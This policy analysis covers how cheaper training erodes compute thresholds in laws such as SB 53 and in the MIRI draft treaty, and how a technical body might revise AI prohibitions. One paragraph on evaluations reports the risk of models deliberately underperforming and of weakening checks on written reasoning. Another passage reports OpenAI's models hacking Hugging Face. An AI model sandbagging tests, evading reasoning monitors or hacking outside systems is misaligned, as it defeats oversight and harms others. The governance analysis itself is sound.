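Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index. The best score has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before, according to the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the longest tasks that models can usually complete, measured by how long they would take a person. For recent models, that length doubles every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post. If the trend held for 27 months, it would grow from one hour to 210 hours, or more than five working weeks.

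Scores on a single test can rise even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the foundation's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That rise took eight months, about as long as a Montreal Protocol adjustment takes to become binding after the parties agree on it.

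Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

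That may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. METR also found no matching acceleration in Epoch's capability index, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that thresholds now go out of date seven times faster than before.

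### The arithmetic of an ageing threshold

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, and then related each model's capability *C* to its training operations *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

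If the yearly factor is *r*, a threshold left unchanged for *t* years is too high by a factor of *r<sup>t</sup>*. The table shows this factor for five rates. The first two periods are roughly how long the United States took to restrict Nvidia's A800 and rented chips, respectively. The last is how long the Montreal Protocol's parties took to go from the first HFC proposal to an amendment.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 12 months | After 27 months | After 7 years |
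| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 | 4 | 90 |
| 3 times | 3 | 12 | 2,200 |
| **6 times** | **6** | **56** | **280,000** |
| 9 times | 9 | 140 | 4.8 million |
| 60 times | 60 | 10,000 | 2.8 trillion |

At the sixfold rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after a year and 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after 27 months. After seven years it would need 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which a single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed could perform in about ten days.

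The other rates come from different ways of measuring progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of three times a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Ho and colleagues estimated nine times a year when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as 60 times a year.

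These figures all assume that the rate stays constant, that it is the same for small and large training runs, and that any developer can use the improvements. The second assumption is doubtful. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Patel and Han's rate may therefore be too low for the largest models. The seven-year figure may be far too high, because it applies progress at the frontier to a run that would fit on one chip. The central estimate is also uncertain, since Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, and at 1 the threshold would not age at all.

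### California's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than this, in many cases far fewer, and that some of these models were among the most capable in the world. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any one training run, 机器之心 reports.

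SB 53 applies to any company with at least one model above the threshold, so Anthropic may still be covered. But a rival that kept every training run below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be outside the law, however capable its models were.

Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about one-hundredth of the level of leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models, though other companies may well use more computation. The objection about small developers doesn't depend on Sacks's number, because Anthropic can afford compliance costs that a start-up can't. SB 53 limits that burden by reserving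 its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions so that they keep applying to developers at the frontier, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027, with more due every year after that. The department can't make the changes itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with the annual recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

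Suppose the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027, the Legislature passes it that September, and it takes effect in January 2028. That would be 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. At the sixfold annual rate, the old threshold would be 56 times too high by then.

### Prohibitions that do not depend on capability

The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent has no numerical threshold, so it will apply to a model released in 2030 as it does to one released now, however little computation the newer one needs. A ban like this goes out of date when someone invents a new kind of harm, which happens less often than someone inventing a new training method. The EU has added to its list of banned practices only once.

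A prohibition is harder to write this way if it aims to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a computation threshold, which ranges from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations across the proposals. These four are the most vulnerable to algorithmic progress, and treaties are also the hardest kind of rule to revise.

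### How large a safety margin would have to be

A government can set a threshold below the level that worries it, so that the threshold remains useful while officials revise it. At the sixfold rate, a tenfold margin lasts 15 months and a hundredfold margin lasts 31. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate training from 10<sup>25</sup> operations and prohibit it from 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundredfold margin. After 31 months, a developer could match the models the proposals were meant to prohibit without reaching the regulated level.

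If a regulator reviews its threshold every year and needs six months to change it, about as long as the European Commission spent on its 2025 export list, the threshold will in the worst case be 18 months old when its replacement takes effect. A margin of about 15 would cover those 18 months at the sixfold rate. The regulator would need a margin of 5 if efficiency tripled each year, 27 if it grew ninefold, and 465 if it grew sixtyfold.

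A revision cycle can therefore keep pace with the central estimate, but not with the fastest one. The drawback is that the rule also covers developers whose models are far from dangerous. They might accept a duty to report their training runs, but a ban at the same level would be much harder to defend.

Lowering the threshold automatically on a published schedule would avoid repeated votes, but the schedule could be wrong. If it were based on sixfold annual progress and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be nearly five times stricter than intended after 27 months.

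### Pretraining loss as a trigger

A regulator could also measure the model instead of the computation used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would not go out of date as training became more efficient, because efficiency gains also lower the loss.

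*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures that 机器之心 took from the two companies' charts. A lower loss is better, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

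| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Developers could also make the loss look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, though probably not every subtler one. Kaplan argues that customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by raising it.

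Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss anyway. They expect a third party to catch the worst abuses and think developers could amend the standard over time. They are more worried that companies would keep inventing better methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities would jump when someone relaxed or broke it.

### What capability tests need

A capability test checks directly whether a model can do something dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. To test for this ability, a developer can have novices simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps.

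Governments and companies would have to agree on which test and score would set off a legal trigger, but benchmarks don't stay useful for long. When the general-knowledge test MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, according to Understanding AI, and companies have since stopped reporting their scores, probably because errors in the questions make it almost impossible to get much above 93%.

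But a benchmark that can no longer rank the best models may still work as a trigger. If a rule covers every model that scores above 80%, it will still cover the best ones after they all reach 93%. It will also cover more and more ordinary models, so it becomes too broad over time, whereas a compute threshold becomes too narrow. Officials would still have to revise the benchmark rule, but a delay would be less dangerous.

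Testers also need access to models before release. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, so anyone testing only public models would have missed the newest abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, but other governments in a treaty might not accept conclusions they couldn't check.

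Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Massachusetts proposal would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. At the sixfold annual rate, training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient in four months.

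A model might also underperform on purpose, or its developer might train it to. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Reviewing written reasoning is becoming a weaker check because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and at least one Claude model has become better at controlling what it writes. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

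### Detecting a gap or deciding what to do

In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, so a regulator could use it to start an investigation but not to impose a restriction. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just too small to trigger the alarm.

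Outsiders are often slow to detect a change because companies keep the data to themselves. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, but the company did not publish the figures until 22 November. METR published its analysis two days later. Officials with a legal right to the data could have reached the same finding months earlier.

When the evidence was public, governments usually took longer to decide what to do about a loophole than to detect it. Nvidia, for example, advertised the A800. BIS asked the public about rented chips in October 2023, ten months before the first detailed press report, but did not restrict them until November 2026. California's threshold now seems to be in the same position, because the problem is known and the next step is a vote. An incident can change the politics, however. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen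 SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face.

AI tools could probably shorten the work between detecting a gap and voting on a fix. Officials could use them to sort public comments, compare national definitions and look for products that would fall just outside a draft rule. If BIS had run its 2022 chip rule through a model before publication, it might well have learned that Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing the connection between chips. Companies can run the same search. Officials would also need to check the results, especially if a company they regulate supplied the model.

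The time saved would be limited. In the Novichok case, governments took 187 days to turn a confirmed attack into a proposal. If AI had cut that to nothing, closing the loophole would have taken 21 months instead of 27. A compute threshold becomes 23 times too high over 21 months, compared with 56 times over 27. The rest of the time went on objection periods, meetings, negotiation and a compulsory 180-day wait, and faster drafting doesn't shorten any of those.

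### The case for and against compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the numbers go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports the thresholds because regulators can measure computation objectively and intervene before a dangerous ability appears, and it recommends giving regulators the power to revise the numbers quickly. A capability test can't replace that early warning, because there is nothing to test until a developer has at least partly trained the model, and by then someone could steal it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every threshold as a compromise between the risk that matters and what a government can measure.

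Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed computation thresholds to work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and describes three ways around them. A developer can let a finished model use more computation on each answer, train a small model to imitate a larger one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Lowering the threshold would not reliably catch any of these.

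The two sides disagree less about a threshold that only determines which developers to scrutinize. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing compute thresholds impose no duties based on how much computation a model uses after training, but it still recommends them as a first screen for models that might be dangerous. A developer with a harmless model loses some time and money if a threshold only triggers reporting and testing, but loses the model if it triggers a ban. Mistakes in either direction are therefore much more serious with a ban.

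It is also hard to get the evidence needed to set any threshold well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53's disclosure duties as a way to collect better evidence before writing stricter rules. That works only if the disclosure threshold is low enough to include the companies whose models matter.

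No revision procedure can keep a compute threshold useful indefinitely if training keeps getting cheaper. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would first have to lower the threshold and then monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling computation would probably be infeasible at any threshold.

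## Should a standing technical body have power to revise AI prohibitions?

A standing technical body could reasonably control the thresholds and definitions in an AI prohibition, as long as governments can overrule it quickly. Governments should probably still decide what to prohibit, because that decision depends on values as well as technical knowledge. Neither the United States nor China has offered an international body either power. China signed an agreement in July 2026 that would let other countries outvote it in a new AI organisation, but that organisation has a much weaker mandate.

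### A body that decides

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would let a technical body act before seeking governments' approval. Its proposed treaty limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body could revise these limits as training methods improve.

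In MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China form an Executive Council, which they can later enlarge. A Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which oversees three limits on training:

| Limit | Operations | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict Threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> | The treaty bans the training run |
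| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10<sup>23</sup> | The treaty bans further training of an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change these numbers, the size of chip cluster that owners may keep unmonitored, and the boundaries of banned research. Each change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either country can veto it.

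The draft is less clear about changes that aren't urgent. Article III has the technical body "propose" them, while Article XIV allows it to "change" definitions subject to a veto. The Article XIV procedure would be much faster, because a change would stand until one of the two governments objected, whereas a proposal would fail if they ignored it.

If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. This power may prove more useful than changing a threshold. The body needs no new definition to use it, but it can only pause runs it knows about.

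MIRI's proposal would also ban research that makes training cheaper, so that the thresholds go out of date more slowly. If the ban worked, the body would seldom need to revise them. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the ban would be much harder to police than a limit on large data centres.

Other proposals are less specific about who would revise the rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. Both treaties rely on international inspectors, but neither lets them rewrite a prohibition. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel laureates and former heads of state signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026 and to enforce them robustly,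 but it did not specify how to update them.

### Keeping the decision with governments

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The administration also fears that Russia and China would shape any global standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

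People who favour strict AI laws can also oppose delegation. Deciding what to prohibit means weighing the risk of a catastrophe against new medicines, jobs and the freedom to do research, and voters cannot dismiss a Director-General who weighs them badly. EU law already reserves such political choices for legislators.

A body with power to tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. MIRI's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, and let them exceed the Strict Threshold. Either of the two governments on the Council could veto an exemption. But if both wanted one for their own laboratories, the other parties could only object, because they have no vote.

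Delegation also makes governments more reluctant to sign a treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A government might accept those terms if it controlled every future change to the rules, but it would be much more cautious if others could change them after it joined.

The weakness in this position is that a fixed compute threshold covers less each year, so a government can weaken a ban by refusing to lower the threshold. MIRI's own consensus rule also allows this. How much it matters depends on how fast training improves, which in turn depends on whether MIRI's ban on research would work.

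### Fixed prohibitions with adjustable annexes

A treaty can also keep its prohibitions in the main text and put definitions and thresholds in annexes that a technical body may adjust. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly like this, although its parties make the adjustments themselves. MIRI's draft similarly leaves details such as the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

The most workable of the three positions is probably for legislatures to ratify the purpose of a ban and the limits of the body's power, while experts keep the measurements up to date. For example, a chemist can correct a molecular structure in an annex without reopening the debate over whether poison gas is acceptable.

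Changing a compute threshold, though, is more than a technical adjustment, because the number largely determines what the ban covers. MIRI estimated that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025. If a body moved that threshold tenfold, it could decide whether dozens of projects were legal.

The main text could therefore describe the danger in words and limit how far the body may move the thresholds. MIRI's draft describes the danger by defining superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and it presumes that unauthorised training above the limits aims to create it. But the draft sets no upper or lower bound on the thresholds. A reasonable limit might let the body lower a threshold a hundredfold before governments had to vote again, which would keep up with about 31 months of efficiency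 gains at the central estimate.

### How consensus weakened the Geneva text

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

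Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but gives an unusually detailed account of how the text changed.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
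| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could also see it negatively.

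The consensus rule let Russia weaken a text that most other states wanted, and it will also apply to whatever they write next. But a majority vote would not have bound Russia or the United States to the new rules, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The majority could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. That would work less well for a ban on training powerful AI models, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

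A consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995, the parties to the same convention agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. The main military powers were willing to give up these lasers, but several of them are now investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

### One evasion and three kinds of body

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and counts each run separately. A developer trains four models with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each and merges them into one system. The total is 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but no single run exceeds the limit. To close this loophole, the parties need a definition that counts the total computation used to build a finished system.

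The merged system appears on 1 March 2027. Inspectors work out how the developer made it by 1 June, and a government proposes a new definition on 1 July. What happens next depends on the procedure:

- **A consensus body** meets every December, and its members then take 11 months to change their laws, as the EU usually does after a Wassenaar meeting.
- **A qualified-majority body** needs six months' notice of a proposal, and its decisions bind after eight months, as with many Montreal Protocol adjustments. It can call a special meeting.
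- **An emergency-listing body** has a Director-General who can issue a temporary definition without waiting for a proposal, and does so two weeks after the inspectors finish. The parties have agreed in advance to apply such orders at once.

| Procedure | Decision | New definition binds | Closure time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus, nobody objects | 1 December 2027 | 1 November 2028 | 20 months |
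| Consensus, one member objects for a year | 1 December 2028 | 1 November 2029 | 32 months |
| Qualified majority | 3 January 2028 | 3 September 2028 | 18 months |
| Emergency listing, later confirmed | 15 June 2027 | 15 June 2027 | 3.5 months |

If nobody objects, majority voting saves only two months. Its main benefit is that a single objector cannot delay a change by another year or block it forever. But if the majority body had to wait for a regular meeting in November 2028, its definition would become binding in July 2029, eight months later than under consensus with no objection.

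The emergency order is by far the fastest, but under MIRI's rule it would lapse on 15 July 2027 unless the Council approved it. If one country vetoed the order, the developer would have to wait only a month before merging models again.

Correcting the definition would not bring the threshold itself up to date, so the parties would probably need a lower number as well.

### How to design the body

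The number of vetoes matters as much as whether vetoes exist. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a change, a two-member council would adopt it 98% of the time, the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement 66% of the time, and the 128 parties in Geneva 28% of the time. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they support MIRI's argument that a small council can respond faster. However, a small council has less legitimacy. Under the MIRI draft, even an amendment to the treaty takes effect once the Council agrees, and the other parties can only recommend changes.

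A fairer voting rule could require a majority in each of two groups of countries, as the Montreal Protocol does for richer and poorer countries. In an AI treaty, the groups could be the countries that host the largest developers and all other countries. If the first group contained only the United States and China, each would still have a veto, since one vote out of two isn't a majority. These vetoes may be unavoidable, because a ban that either country rejected would do little to stop the most advanced training.

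An opt-out procedure works less well for AI than for shipping. A shipowner whose government rejects a safety rule still needs to use other countries' ports, but an AI developer can train a model in the one country that objects and sell access everywhere. The parties could respond by denying that country advanced chips, as MIRI proposes for countries outside its treaty. Or they could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an objection leads to a vote that binds the objector.

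Allowing the body only to tighten the rules would protect them from lobbying, but it would also prevent the body from correcting rules that are too strict. A threshold set too low, for example, could stop harmless research for years. It would be better to let the body tighten rules by a simple majority but require a two-thirds vote to relax them. Broad exemptions should also require a two-thirds vote, or officials could avoid that requirement by exempting one project after another.

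Emergency measures should last until governments can vote on them. Thirty days may be enough for two countries with a permanent council. In the example above, the majority body could not vote until almost seven months after the emergency order, so a 30-day order would lapse about six months before the vote. The treaty should also stop a Director-General from reissuing a lapsed order without new evidence. MIRI's draft does not address this, so a Director-General might be able to keep a rejected rule in force by reissuing it every month.

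Requiring the body to give reasons would help governments decide whether to confirm an order and make favouritism easier to spot. MIRI's proposal requires an explanation for amendments and a public statement when a country takes action against another's AI programme, but no explanation for an emergency change to a threshold. Because the evidence may be secret or may show others how to evade the rule, the body could publish a short explanation and give the full evidence to governments in confidence.

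Finding members who are both expert and independent would be at least as hard as it is for the existing AI panels. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Barring people who currently work for or own shares in an AI company, and requiring a waiting period for those who have left one, seems more practical than excluding everyone who has ever worked for one. Article III of the MIRI draft contains no such rules. It does give the Director-General some protection, because the Council acts by consensus, so neither country alone could dismiss the Director-General.

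Someone outside the body should be able to review its decisions. In MIRI's draft, a party can challenge how others apply the treaty, but the Executive Council judges the dispute, even when it approved the disputed rule. A conference of the parties meets every three years, which is too late for a company that has had to stop a training run. An assembly could have 90 days to overturn a change by a two-thirds vote, while a court checks whether the body stayed within its powers and considered the evidence. The change should normally stay in force during both reviews, because otherwise a developer could delay it by suing.

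### What governments said in 2026

American officials repeated their opposition to global AI governance throughout the year. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Washington has left some room for cooperation. Nextgov reports that a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms".

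China supports global rules in principle. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. None of these positions commits China to letting a technical body restrict its developers.

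China has gone further in building its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is supposed to coordinate members' rules and technical standards, share AI technology and address risks, but only for civilian AI.

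WAICO's council seeks consensus but can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting (Magliveras 2026). If all 29 signatories join, at least 20 must attend for the council to decide anything, and if exactly 20 vote, 14 votes would be enough. China and Russia have therefore accepted that other members could outvote them on at least some AI questions. This was easier to accept because the agreement contains no prohibitions for the council to tighten. Magliveras, a law professor, thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules, but expects the EU and some other governments to stay out.

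WAICO would also need strong rules on conflicts of interest before it could regulate anyone. It can accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its work. An AI company could therefore help fund the organisation that coordinates rules for its industry.

In September, about 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026). The United States did not join them. The idea resembled a proposal from Anthropic.

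That same week, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". The channel gives neither country a say over the other's rules. It resembles a hotline between American and Chinese officials, one of the preparatory steps MIRI recommends, and could help both governments learn of a dangerous model sooner.
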